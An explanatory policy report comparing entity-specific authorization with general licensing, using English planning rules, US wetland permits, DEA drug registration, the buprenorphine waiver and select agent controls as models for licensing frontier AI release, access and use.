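# Entity-specific authorization and general licensing for high-risk AI deployment

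## The two kinds of permission

A government that considers an activity useful but dangerous can forbid it in general and allow exceptions in two ways. With an entity-specific authorization, which some laws call a specific or individual license, it examines the case of a named person or organization and approves that party, usually for stated uses. With a general license, it publishes conditions in advance and lets anyone who meets them go ahead without an individual decision. Governments have long used both kinds for drugs, pathogens, exports and radioactive material, and some now use them for artificial intelligence (AI).

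A driving license is an everyday example of an entity-specific authorization. An authority tests one person, licenses only that person to drive certain classes of vehicle, and can take the license away. The planning rules for house extensions in England include a general license. Building work there needs planning permission, but a national order grants it in advance for many small works, according to the government's guidance *When is permission required?* (2014). The owner of a detached house may build a single-storey extension reaching up to four metres behind the original rear wall (three metres for other houses) without applying. The conditions are public and concern the building rather than the builder. Under the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Permitted development rights for householders*, for instance, the extension may not be taller than four metres, and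 extensions and outbuildings together may not cover more than half the land around the original house.

Both examples are permits in law because they rest on a prohibition. In *The Permit Power Revisited* (2016), law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl define a permit as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit, where the statute gives the agency that power, the agency has discretion in using it, and a court can review the result. A "certificate" or "conditional exemption" with these features is also a permit. A true exemption takes an activity out of the regime altogether, so the agency cannot pull a single worrying project back in, as it can under a general license. The two kinds of permit differ in their default. A general license makes the activity lawful until the agency withdraws its approval, while an entity-specific system keeps the activity unlawful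 until the agency approves it.

### Between the two ends

Most real systems lie somewhere in between, and the English rules on extensions cover the whole range. Outside protected areas, the owner of the detached house may extend it by more than four metres, up to eight, but must first notify the local planning authority, which gives the adjoining neighbours a chance to object. Work may start once the authority approves, replies that no approval is necessary, or lets 42 days pass without a decision. Beyond eight metres, the owner must make an ordinary planning application and can't start work just because the authority hasn't decided in time.

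Notification is the lightest requirement a government can add to a general license. The user tells the authority that it is acting under the license but does not wait for approval. A waiting period makes the notice more like an application. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which controls the filling of wetlands under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, issues general licenses called nationwide permits. Some require no paperwork. Most require a notice before construction, which the Corps has 45 days to review, according to the Wetlands Deskbook's *Federal Wetlands Law Permits Under §404*. In some cases the notice must include detailed plans for offsetting the damage, and the builder must wait for the Corps's approval.

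Registration puts a named party on an official list. The entry may follow a full review of the applicant or may be a formality, so the term alone doesn't indicate how closely the party was examined. Pre-approving a recipient combines individual review with general permission. The authority reviews one customer once, and suppliers may then ship listed goods to that customer without a license for each shipment. In US export control, a foreign customer approved this way is called a validated end user.

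An agency can move along this range, within limits, by adding or dropping conditions. Biber and Ruhl warn that a general license can become so specific that a court treats each use of it as an individual decision and requires the same procedures. American courts have split over when a single project's use of a general water-pollution permit requires public notice and comment.

### What the terms of a permission settle

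The drafters of any permission have to decide whom it covers and for what. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers economic sanctions, issues general licenses that cover everyone who meets the conditions and specific licenses that cover only the licensee, for one transaction or a series. Quantity limits matter most in general licenses, because nobody reviews each case. Nationwide Permit 13, for example, lets landowners build sea walls and other barriers against erosion. Its 2012 version was mostly confined to walls under 500 feet long. It also limited material below the high-water line to an average of one cubic yard per running foot, though a Corps district engineer could waive this second limit.

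Permits under the Clean Water Act last five years, and the holder of an individual permit to discharge pollutants must apply for renewal 180 days before it expires. But in *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*, Benn and Fewell (2016), who had both held senior posts at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), report that state and federal agencies were overwhelmed by the number of permits and let many old ones continue indefinitely. On their account, an expiry date leads to a new review only if the agency has enough staff to do one.

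The authority may review nothing beforehand, a notice, a few specified matters, or the whole project. In England, some pre-granted permissions require "prior approval", a light check in which the authority may consider only the matters on a fixed list, such as traffic, noise and flood risk for a mid-sized farm shop.

Withdrawal also differs in reach. An English planning authority can cancel a pre-granted permission across a defined area. Under the rules that a federal court summarized in *Ouachita Riverkeeper, Inc. et al v. Bostick et al*, a Corps district engineer can suspend or revoke a nationwide permit for one builder, even after confirming in writing that it applies. The engineer can also require a builder whose project would do too much damage to apply for an individual permit. The Corps must hold a public hearing to revoke the permit for everyone, but it can let the permit lapse after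 five years without any procedure.

### When each kind fits

Biber and Ruhl's theory starts from who does the work of permitting, and when. With a general license, the agency does most of it at the outset. It has to find that the whole category of activity is acceptable, assess the likely impacts, take public comments and, if someone sues, defend the result in court. After that, users may not have to submit anything, and the agency may have nothing left to decide. An entity-specific system takes little work to set up, because the agency only has to write procedures and standards, but a lot of work to run. Each applicant submits a file, the agency studies it and negotiates terms, the public may comment, and the final order may be challenged in court.

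The EPA's permits for discharges into water illustrate the difference in scale. According to Benn and Fewell's 2016 figures, there were about 46,700 individual permits, while some 775 general permits covered about 684,500 permittees, more than half of whom applied pesticides. An individual permit typically took six months or longer to obtain, and reissuing one for a major discharger could take up to five years.

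Individual review mainly lets an agency tailor its decisions, refusing one project and rewriting the terms of the next. Biber and Ruhl argue that this is justified only where the potential harm is large and tailoring can reduce it. One analysis is enough for instances that are much alike, and even a perfectly tailored permit prevents little if each instance can do little harm. They derive a set of defaults from this argument.

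| | Instances much alike | Instances very different |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk of harm** | General license | Intermediate form |
| **High risk of harm** | Intermediate form | Entity-specific authorization |

Other considerations can lead an agency to depart from the default. Paperwork is a fixed cost, so individual permits burden small firms most and favor incumbents who already hold one. But an agency learns from applications who is doing what and where, which helps it enforce the law and, over time, understand the activity. Outsiders can also comment on applications. Biber and Ruhl would move toward general licensing when several such considerations favor it, but they caution against doing so for only one reason, especially political resistance.

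The Clean Water Act, which inspired the theory, allows general permits for wetlands only if the harm is minimal both in each instance and in total. But in *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, a summary for general readers, Biber and Ruhl call greenhouse gases the kind of problem for which general permits are best suited, even though the total harm is large. They do so because there are too many sources for any agency to review individually. The EPA once estimated that six million might need permits for their emissions under the Clean Air Act. A general license can therefore be justified either because the activity is harmless enough to need no individual review or because individual review is impossible. The second justification gives no assurance about the harm.

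A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, admired the article but objected to its treatment of entry barriers. Biber and Ruhl suggest that burdensome paperwork can screen out activities that do harm for little benefit. The reviewer would rather tax the harm directly, because a tax can match the damage and at least moves money to the public, while time spent on forms is lost.

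### Epstein's warning and the replies

The theory began as a response to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who argued in "The Permit Power Meets the Constitution" (1995) that permits turn the proper distribution of power in a legal system upside down, and called the practice a "racket". Jason Scott Johnston, who shares this view, explains it by comparing permits with the common law. Under the common law, an owner may build or manufacture freely but must pay damages if a neighbor suffers harm. A court can order the owner to stop, but only after weighing the harm against the value of the activity. Under a permit system, the agency can stop the owner simply by refusing a permit, and an owner who goes ahead anyway risks fines and prison. Officials can therefore demand something in return for a permit. In Johnston's account of wetland permits, landowners commonly get to build by paying a private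 firm that promises to preserve land elsewhere.

Defenders of permits usually argue that some harm is irreversible, or too great for any damages to make up for, so a lawsuit afterward comes too late. Johnston replies that a system justified this way ends up approving much of the development anyway, in exchange for a payment.

In the original *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2014) agree with Epstein that the permit power is vast and ripe for abuse, and that scholars had ignored it. They reject most of the rest of his argument as a caricature because he treated every permit as a negotiation between an official and a supplicant. A general license removes most of that negotiation because an official with no application to decide has little to bargain with. The agency also usually cannot revoke the license for everyone without going through public procedures.

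But this protects permit holders more than the people who live with the consequences, and Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, see the real abuse there. They accept the theory of general permits but doubt the agencies that issue them. They argue that the Corps has every incentive to stretch its general permits, which save it staff time and political trouble, while environmental groups can afford to challenge only a few of the 52 nationwide permits then in force. Congress also never defined the "minimal" harm that the statute allows. The paper's main example is Nationwide Permit 13, which covers sea walls.

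Two of the three, Sapp and Lipscomb, had a stake in the matter. They appear as lawyers for the conservation groups that challenged that same permit in the United States District Court, District of Columbia's *NWF v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2016). The judge held that the groups lacked standing to sue, so the case did not settle whether the permit was lawful, but it supports Sapp and colleagues' point that outsiders find a general license hard to contest. In a complaint of July 2026, AL Rivers Alliance (2026) alleges that the Corps reissued Nationwide Permit 12, another that Sapp and colleagues had singled out, by relying on remedial measures that the Corps itself acknowledges do not work, and that it left the analysis of cumulative harm to its local engineers. Developers object to the permits too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Corps of Engineers’ Nationwide Permits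 Program* records their view that the permits are too complex and full of arbitrary restrictions.

Biber and Ruhl describe a general permit as, in effect, an invitation to act without legal liability so long as one meets the conditions. Benn and Fewell respond that holders face the same civil and criminal penalties as anyone with an individual permit, and cite a $4.3 million case in 2008 against four of the largest US home builders. The two pairs hardly disagree, since Biber and Ruhl's description covers only holders who meet the conditions. The practical difficulty is detecting violations. Benn and Fewell concede that general-permit holders are more likely to escape enforcement because there are so many of them. If a general license doesn't require holders to notify the agency, the agency won't know whom to inspect.

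Epstein and Sapp's group worry about largely the same official discretion, exercised at different times. In an entity-specific system, officials exercise it when they decide on each applicant, who may have to give something up to get approval. With a general license, they exercise it when they define the category, and if they define it too broadly, the harm falls on people who never took part.

### The Administrative Conference's advice

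The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, hired Biber and Ruhl as consultants and in December 2015 adopted the nonbinding Recommendation 2015-4 on permit design. The recommendation, published in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2015), lists eight conditions that favor general permits and eight that favor specific ones. Small and similar effects favor a general permit, as does a wish to encourage the activity or keep entry easy. Large or variable effects favor a specific one, as does a need for detailed information, close monitoring or discretion in enforcement. Where the conditions conflict, the Conference suggests a hybrid.

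Biber and Ruhl note some differences between their scheme and the Conference's. They let harm and variance set the default and use the other factors to adjust it, whereas the Conference tells agencies to weigh all the factors together. The Conference also gives more weight to an agency's budget. An agency that cannot pay the upfront cost of designing a general permit has a reason to prefer specific ones, even though these cost more to run. The Conference also asks agencies to review their permit systems periodically and to build in data collection, so that they can revise their initial choice between the two kinds.

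### What there is to permit in AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The developer is the organization that trained it. An operator is an organization that uses the model in its own work or in a product, such as a bank that has it check software or a company that builds a tutoring app on it. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

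Some developers keep a model's weights on computers they control and serve the model over the internet. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can check who a customer is, restrict what the model will do for that customer, and close the account. Other developers publish the weights. People can then copy the model, modify it and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it, and nobody can recall the copies.

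A government might permit the release of a model, access to it, or a particular use of it. Permission to release a model covers what its developer may offer, permission for access covers which operators may have the model, and permission for use covers activities such as searching for security flaws or recommending medical treatment. The government can choose between an entity-specific authorization and a general license separately for each. For example, it could examine one model and approve its release, open access to any company that meets published security conditions, and still require a hospital to obtain individual approval before using the model to advise on treatment. Anyone who proposes to "license AI" has to specify which of these the license would cover.

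Publishing a model's weights removes some of the options. When a developer serves the model, it can enforce access permissions and cut off an operator whose permission the government withdraws. Once the weights are public, no one controls access to them. Revoking the permission to release them stops further official distribution but leaves existing copies in use. A government can still regulate uses, but like an agency whose general license requires no notice, it would have rules that apply to everyone and no record of who is acting under them.

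## Controlled drugs: registration of each handler

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires an entity-specific authorization at nearly every step of a controlled drug's supply chain. Anyone who makes, imports, distributes, prescribes, dispenses or does research with such a drug must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The law exempts patients, delivery companies and a registrant's employees. Registrants may supply the drug only to one another until a doctor or pharmacist hands it to a patient. Officials call any leak from this closed chain "diversion".

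The Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I covers drugs, such as heroin, that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use in the United States. Schedule II covers medicines that people readily abuse, such as the opioid painkiller oxycodone. The risk of abuse falls from Schedule II to Schedule V.

A registration covers one place of business, one kind of activity and the drug schedules it lists. A company with two warehouses needs two registrations, and a doctor's registration does not cover running a pharmacy. PolicyRisk's *DEA Shuts Down Doc for 4,200 Unlicensed Drug Prescriptions* (2026) describes a doctor who lost two registrations after a clinic filled some 4,244 prescriptions without a pharmacy registration. Manufacturers get narrower terms. A notice printed with the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Importer of Controlled Substances Application* (2026) limits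 one company's work with ecgonine, a chemical relative of cocaine, to bulk manufacture for one stated purpose.

Each year, the DEA also sets a national production ceiling for every drug in Schedules I and II and issues more than 3,600 quotas, according to its *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. These quotas apply to manufacturers and do not limit what a distributor may sell or a doctor may prescribe.

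### Doctors, researchers and manufacturers

The DEA has over 2.2 million registrants, and the number grows by about 3 percent a year. More than 1.9 million are medical practitioners, including doctors, dentists, nurse practitioners and vets. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) describes how they register. A doctor applies online and pays $888 for a three-year registration. One of 81 registration specialists checks the applicant's Social Security number, address, background and state license, and must refer anything worrying to an investigator. Otherwise the specialist approves the application, generally without a supervisor's review.

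Renewals get even less review. Between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, the DEA's computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals that no specialist or investigator reviewed. The auditors took the term "auto-approved" for these renewals from the DEA's own documents, but the agency objected to it. The auditors also asked for the risk assessment behind this practice, and the DEA couldn't find one.

Although each doctor registers individually, registration therefore works much like a general license with a notification and a fee. A state board does the serious examination earlier, when it licenses the doctor. By statute, the DEA must then register any practitioner whose state allows the work, unless the agency finds that registration would be "inconsistent with the public interest". To decide this, the DEA considers the state board's recommendation, the applicant's experience, drug convictions,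 compliance with drug laws and any other conduct that threatens public health.

It is unclear whether the light review lets in many unsuitable people. Of the 300 registered practitioners the auditors checked, 297 had active state licenses. Eight of the 300 had arrests and periods of probation on their licensing records, and specialists had referred only two of them for further review. The DEA has since examined the other six and reports no misconduct with controlled drugs. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, flagged 864 of 1.4 million registrants as possibly ineligible or at higher risk of diversion. These shares are small, but both checks could find only problems that someone had already recorded, and the auditors did not choose their 300 practitioners at random.

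For manufacturers, by contrast, the presumption is against registration. The DEA can register a manufacturer of Schedule I or II drugs only if it finds that doing so is consistent with the public interest and US treaty obligations, and at a hearing the applicant must prove this. The agency publishes each bulk manufacturer's application, and existing manufacturers of the same drug may object. A researcher who wants to use a Schedule I drug has traditionally submitted a study protocol. The Department of Health and Human Services reviews the protocol's scientific merit and the researcher's competence, while the DEA reviews security.

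| | Medical practitioner | Researcher using Schedule I drugs | Manufacturer of Schedule I or II drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main test** | State license, and no finding against the public interest | Health department's judgment of researcher and protocol; DEA's judgment of security | DEA finding in favor, on public interest and treaties |
| **Term** | Three years | One year | One year |
| **Fee per term** | $888 | $296 | $3,699 |

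The fees pay for the whole program, which cost about $663 million in fiscal year 2025. Practitioners who prescribe, dispense or do research contribute over 94 percent of the fees, though they get the least scrutiny.

### Taking a registration away

The DEA may revoke a registration on five main grounds: a false statement in the application, a drug felony, loss of the state license, exclusion from federal health programs, or acts that make the registration inconsistent with the public interest. It first serves an order to show cause, which sets out the allegations. The registrant has 30 days to ask for a hearing. An administrative law judge then hears witnesses and recommends an outcome, the head of the DEA decides, and the registrant can appeal to a federal court. The registrant may normally keep working in the meantime. If the DEA sees an imminent danger, it can issue an immediate suspension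 order and hold the hearing afterward. In the clinic case, the DEA suspended the doctor in October 2024 and published the revocation 16 months later, in February 2026.

The agency seldom uses these powers. In fiscal year 2025 it issued 135 orders to show cause and 41 immediate suspensions. That total was a record, but it amounted to only about one action for every 12,500 registrants. The agency also does not search very hard for violations. It had fewer than 700 investigators in April 2025, and until recently its annual plan for routine inspections set no number for medical practitioners, so most cases against them began with a complaint or a tip. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended including practitioners in the plan. The DEA included some for 2026 but did not explain how it chose the number.

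### One cannabis grower for half a century

The strict review of manufacturers hurt cannabis research most. The University of Mississippi began growing cannabis for scientists under a federal contract in 1968, and it was the only grower the DEA registered for this purpose until 2021. The statute requires the DEA to limit bulk manufacturers of Schedule I and II drugs to a number that can supply the country under adequately competitive conditions. A 1961 international treaty also requires governments to control cannabis crops. The DEA read the two together as reasons to keep a single supplier.

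Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this policy by applying in 2001 to grow cannabis for medical studies. An administrative law judge recommended approval in 2007, but the DEA refused in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. By then many states allowed medical cannabis, and patients were buying products that no American scientist could lawfully obtain for a trial. Researchers complained that the Mississippi crop was weak and very different from what dispensaries sold.

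In 2016 the DEA announced that it would accept more growers. More than 30 applied over the next three years, but the agency did not decide any of the applications. One applicant, the Scottsdale Research Institute, sued in 2019 to force an answer. The DEA wrote new rules in 2020 and registered more growers in 2021. The institute must still ask permission for further work, and its latest request appears in the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Application* (2026).

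Nobody had shown that a second grower would be dangerous. Under an entity-specific system, an agency can limit entry by refusing applications or by not answering them. Not answering is harder to challenge, because an applicant without a decision has nothing to appeal and must first persuade a court that the delay is unlawful.

### Notice for some researchers

Congress eased part of this system in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act), signed on July 16, 2025. The Act permanently places fentanyl-related substances, chemical variants of the synthetic opioid fentanyl, in Schedule I. Because that alone would have made them harder to study, the Act also changes the rules for research on Schedule I drugs in general, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* explains.

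According to Mondaq's *HALT Fentanyl Act Clarification of the Campus DEA Research Registration*, the easier route covers only studies that certain federal agencies conduct or fund, or that run under an active investigational new drug application, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) filing that allows a sponsor to test a drug in people. Employees of a research institution may also work under its registration.

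A qualifying researcher sends the DEA a notice that, according to BrainFutures (2026), states the drug and quantity and includes proof that the study is eligible (such as the FDA application number or the federal grant number) and evidence that state law allows the work. A researcher who is already registered for research with Schedule I or II drugs may start 30 days after sending the notice, without further DEA approval. For anyone else, the notice counts as an application, and the DEA has 45 days to grant the registration or serve an order to show cause.

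The Act therefore lets researchers notify the DEA instead of seeking approval only if the DEA has already approved them and another federal body has some part in the project. Someone new to the field still needs an individual decision, which now has a deadline. A registered scientist with private funding and no FDA filing cannot use this route. For projects that qualify, Congress kept the review of the person and dropped the DEA's separate review of the project, much as US export control does for a validated end user.

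It is unclear how much this has changed in laboratories. The Act gave the Attorney General until January 16, 2026, to issue interim rules. SSDP's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026), a statement by a student group that campaigns for drug-policy reform, reports that none had appeared by the first anniversary and that the new routes "still exist largely on paper". The group has an interest in the matter, but a missed deadline is easy to check. The 30-day notice clause does not depend on the rules, but a university has good reason to wait for them because it risks its registration if it misreads the law.

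### Registered distributors in the opioid epidemic

The DEA was far too permissive with opioid painkillers in the same decades that it turned away cannabis growers. The manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies that supplied the pills were all registered, as were the doctors who prescribed them, so each company had permission to do business with the next. In one case, wholesalers sent almost nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

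The main official account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), which covers 2010 to 2017. The review found that the DEA was slow to respond to the opioid epidemic at several points when it could have acted. By 2013 the DEA had raised its ceiling on oxycodone production to more than four times the 2002 level, and it did not make a large cut, of 25 percent, until 2017. It also did not adequately vet all new applicants, and from 2013 it rarely used immediate suspension orders, its strongest tool.

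The failure of the reporting system is the most telling, because reports were supposed to make up for the lack of limits on each sale. Federal rules require manufacturers and distributors to tell the DEA about suspicious orders, meaning orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern. About 1,400 companies had this duty, but the database the DEA built for the reports in 2008 held reports from only eight, which had agreed to send them to headquarters. The others mostly reported to field offices, and nobody entered those reports into the database. When the reviewers asked to see them, the DEA could not find them. A second database, of actual sales, could lag by a year because some companies reported only quarterly.

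From 2006, the DEA did bring civil and administrative cases against more than a dozen distributors over a decade, the Press Herald reported. The reviewers date the later drop in suspensions from 2013, so the 2016 law for which some critics blame Congress can't have started it. That law raised the standard of danger that the DEA must show before suspending a registrant, and it may have contributed to the decline. The enforcement failure explains only part of the deaths, because heroin and then illegally made fentanyl drove the later waves of the epidemic, and no registration system covers smugglers. However, many people who used those drugs had started with prescription pills.

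The DEA has since cut production quotas sharply, and prescriptions for the affected opioids fell by more than 36 percent between January 2017 and August 2019, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). The SUPPORT Act of 2018 required the DEA to collect suspicious-order reports in one central database, which opened in October 2019. In 2022 the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle lawsuits by states and local governments, and to monitor orders through a shared clearinghouse. The DEA's 41 immediate suspensions in 2025 suggest that it has regained some willingness to act. But the 2026 audit found that the agency still approved practitioners with little checking, seven years after the inspector general had criticized its vetting.

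Through registration, the DEA knew who the distributors were and could have suspended any of them. But its approval covered each company's identity and premises, not the quantities sold, which were the danger. Someone had to read the sales data every month and act on them. An authority that approves named parties still needs to monitor what they do afterward, and the DEA's monitoring was hardly working.

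### The buprenorphine waiver

The epidemic also led Congress to remove a special permission called the X-waiver, which makes it possible to see what effect the waiver had. It applied to buprenorphine, a Schedule III opioid that relieves craving and withdrawal without the full high of other opioids. Doctors prescribe buprenorphine for pain and for opioid addiction. Any doctor with an ordinary DEA registration could prescribe it for pain, but to prescribe it for addiction outside a specialized clinic, a doctor also needed the waiver.

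Until 2000, patients could get opioid medication for addiction only at the clinics. Congress created the waiver that year to widen access. Doctors had to take eight hours of training and could treat no more than 30 patients at first. *At a Crossroads*, a history of the waiver, describes how the government loosened these terms. In 2006 it raised the cap to 100 patients after a doctor's first year. In 2016 it raised the cap to 275 for some prescribers and made nurse practitioners and physician assistants eligible after 24 hours of training. In April 2021 it dropped the training requirement for anyone treating 30 patients or fewer.

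Hayes, Cash and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts*, cite an estimate that under 5 percent of licensed physicians had a waiver in 2020. Critics argued that the training was a burden, that waiver holders attracted DEA audits, and that singling out buprenorphine, a fairly safe drug, stigmatized both the drug and the patients who took it. Congress abolished the waiver and its patient caps in December 2022, though researchers usually date the change from January 2023. The same law requires nearly all DEA-registered practitioners to complete a one-time eight hours of training on addiction, whether or not they treat it. Practitioners confirm that they have done so by ticking a box on the registration form, and the DEA doesn't ask for proof.

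The Drug Enforcement Administration's rulemaking lagged well behind Congress. In 2018, the SUPPORT Act changed, among other things, who could qualify for a waiver. The agency's final rule for those changes, *Implementation of the Substance Use-Disorder Prevention that Promotes Opioid Recovery and Treatment* (2026), appeared in June 2026, more than three years after the waiver had ended.

### More prescribers, about as many patients

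ASPE, the health department's policy research office, estimated that dropping the training requirement in 2021 led to 5,830 additional waivers by the end of that year, 16 percent more than the earlier trend predicted. But *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements*, a study of 33 hard-hit communities in four states, found that the change generally did not increase the number of waiver holders who prescribed the drug or the number of patients who received it.

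Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known national study of the abolition in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. They counted prescribers and patients each month in 2022 and 2023, using a database that captures about 92 percent of filled prescriptions. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and tests whether the numbers afterward jump from that trend or rise at a different rate.

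Mendoza reports in *One Year After 'X Waiver' Axing, Few New Patients Prescribed Meds* that the number of clinicians prescribing buprenorphine in a month grew from 38,684 in January 2022 to 42,158 that December. In January 2023, after the X waiver ended, the number jumped by 1,938 above the trend, and it then grew by 595 more prescribers a month than before. By December 2023 there were 53,635 prescribers, 27 percent more than a year earlier.

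The number of patients did not clearly jump in January 2023, and its monthly growth rate did not clearly change. It had risen slightly during 2022, from 810,911 to 831,656 a month. The estimated jump in January 2023 was 2,683 patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 6,751 to a gain of 12,117. The top of that range is only about 1.5 percent of all patients. By the end of 2023, about 845,000 people were filling prescriptions, 2 percent more than a year before, according to an Associated Press story in the Dayton Daily News. That works out to roughly 16 patients per prescriber, down from 20.

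One result did favor the reform. The number of people starting treatment rose by 5,245 in January 2023, after falling through most of 2022. It did not keep growing afterward. In December 2023, 48,247 people started, compared with 46,565 a year earlier. If more people start while the total number in treatment barely changes, more must also be stopping, so some of the benefit may have gone to people who did not stay in treatment for long.

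*Buprenorphine Treatment for Substance Use Disorder* (2024), which the DEA commissioned from IQVIA, shows the same split between prescribers and patients. Chua's team also used IQVIA's prescription data. IQVIA counted 85,696 different prescribers between July 2022 and May 2023 and 116,429 between June 2023 and April 2024, a rise of 36 percent. These totals are higher than Chua's because they cover 11 months instead of one. The comparison is a poor test of the abolition because the "before" period includes more than four months after the waiver ended. IQVIA chose the June date because of the new training requirement. Its patient figures are more useful. The average monthly gain was 4,000 to 6,000 patients from 2019 to 2021, then fell to 1,741 in 2022, while the waiver was still in force, and to 671 in 2023.

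In Massachusetts, Hayes and colleagues used state prescription records to compare the 12 months before the change with the 12 months after. They found no shift in the number of prescriptions. The median monthly number of prescribers rose from 2,668 to about 2,873, while the median monthly number of patients fell from 37,014 to 35,745. The number of buprenorphine patients had already been falling before the abolition and continued to fall afterward. Among emergency physicians, whom the reformers had particularly hoped to recruit, an earlier decline in prescribing leveled off but did not reverse.

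*Assessing the Initial Impact of X-Waiver Elimination on Buprenorphine Prescribing* (2026), a study of electronic health records, provides the main evidence on the other side. Among adults newly diagnosed with opioid addiction, 18.8 percent received buprenorphine in 2021 and 2022, and 19.6 percent did in 2023 and 2024. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of starting treatment were 14 percent higher in the later period. The unadjusted odds were only about 5 percent higher, so most of the effect comes from the adjustment. The study also compares the two periods without allowing for a trend that was already under way. Still, it measures people starting treatment, the one patient figure that also rose in Chua's data, so the two results are reasonably consistent.

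### Why patients did not follow

The simplest explanation is that the waiver was one barrier among several. Chua and other experts list insurance hurdles, price, pharmacies that don't stock the drug, and doctors who think patients with addiction take too much time. Some patients don't want an opioid-based medicine, and it can set off withdrawal in people who use fentanyl. The shortage at pharmacies may partly result from the earlier failure, because distributors now watch for unusual orders of opioids, including buprenorphine.

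Congress also left state law in place when it removed the federal permission. Platt, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that 18 states and the District of Columbia had their own explicit rules on prescribing buprenorphine for addiction in September 2024. Some states restrict prescribing by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who account for much of the growth in prescribers.

New prescribers may also treat few people or take over patients from others. A study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, summarized by This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025), found that the abolition coincided with more prescribers but fewer patients and prescriptions per prescriber. IQVIA's largest percentage increases were among hospital doctors (70 percent), emergency doctors (50 percent) and physician assistants (50 percent). Hospital and emergency doctors often see a patient only once, so someone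 else has to continue the treatment.

A harder problem for all these studies is that abolishing the waiver may have helped while something else hid the benefit. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, pays for much of the treatment. During the pandemic, states kept people enrolled without checking whether they still qualified. The checks resumed in 2023, just after the waiver ended, and many people lost their coverage. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) describes two studies, led by researchers at Rutgers University, that show the importance of Medicaid. Buprenorphine prescribing rose by 27.3 percent between 2018 and 2024 in states that widened Medicaid eligibility during that time. It rose by 11.6 percent in states that had done so earlier and fell by 2.1 percent in states that never did. A national before-and-after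 comparison can't separate the effects of losing coverage from those of ending the waiver, because both happened everywhere within a few months.

That is a reason to doubt that the abolition had no effect, but a large hidden effect seems unlikely. Patient growth had slowed in 2022, before the coverage checks resumed, and the easing of 2021 had not brought in more patients either. Practical help for prescribers can reduce some barriers that permission alone does not. The University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* describes a program that gave local prescribers free consultations and training. As the program spread across the state, while the waiver was still in force, the numbers of prescribers and patients rose in the counties it reached but not in those still waiting. The counties probably did not join in random order, but this design at least has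 a comparison group, which the national studies lack.

Supporters of deregulation often point to France. Hayes and colleagues cite a 79 percent fall in overdose deaths there from 1995 to 1999, after the country let doctors prescribe buprenorphine freely, while the number of people in treatment rose by more than 95 percent. France also expanded other services for drug users in those years, and its national health insurance paid for the drug. The American reform changed who could prescribe buprenorphine but not how it was paid for.

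The studies provide much less evidence on whether the waiver had prevented any harm. IQVIA's data can't distinguish proper use from misuse or diversion, and the company called for further monitoring in case more prescribers led to more diversion. The other studies counted prescribers, prescriptions and patients. The case that the waiver was safe to remove therefore rests mainly on what doctors already knew about the drug, with very little support from data collected since 2022.

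## Dangerous pathogens and toxins: approval of each laboratory and person

The US government controls the most dangerous microbes and toxins far more closely than it controls medicines. It approves the institution that wants to hold them, each person who will have access, the work they will do and each transfer to another institution. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) run together, gives these approvals. "Select agents" are microbes and toxins that the government lists because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. They include the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease and the toxin ricin.

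### From shipments to possession

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. He used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited him from acquiring the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

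Congress responded in 1996 with a law under which the CDC listed dangerous agents and registered the laboratories that shipped or received them. A laboratory that kept an agent without shipping or receiving it did not have to register. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had sent or received it since April 1997.

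Two further laws extended the controls to possession. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain classes of people from possessing select agents and made it a crime to hold any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justified. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended registration to possession and use, authorized inspections, and required the USDA to draw up its own list of animal and plant diseases.

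### One laboratory's path through the program

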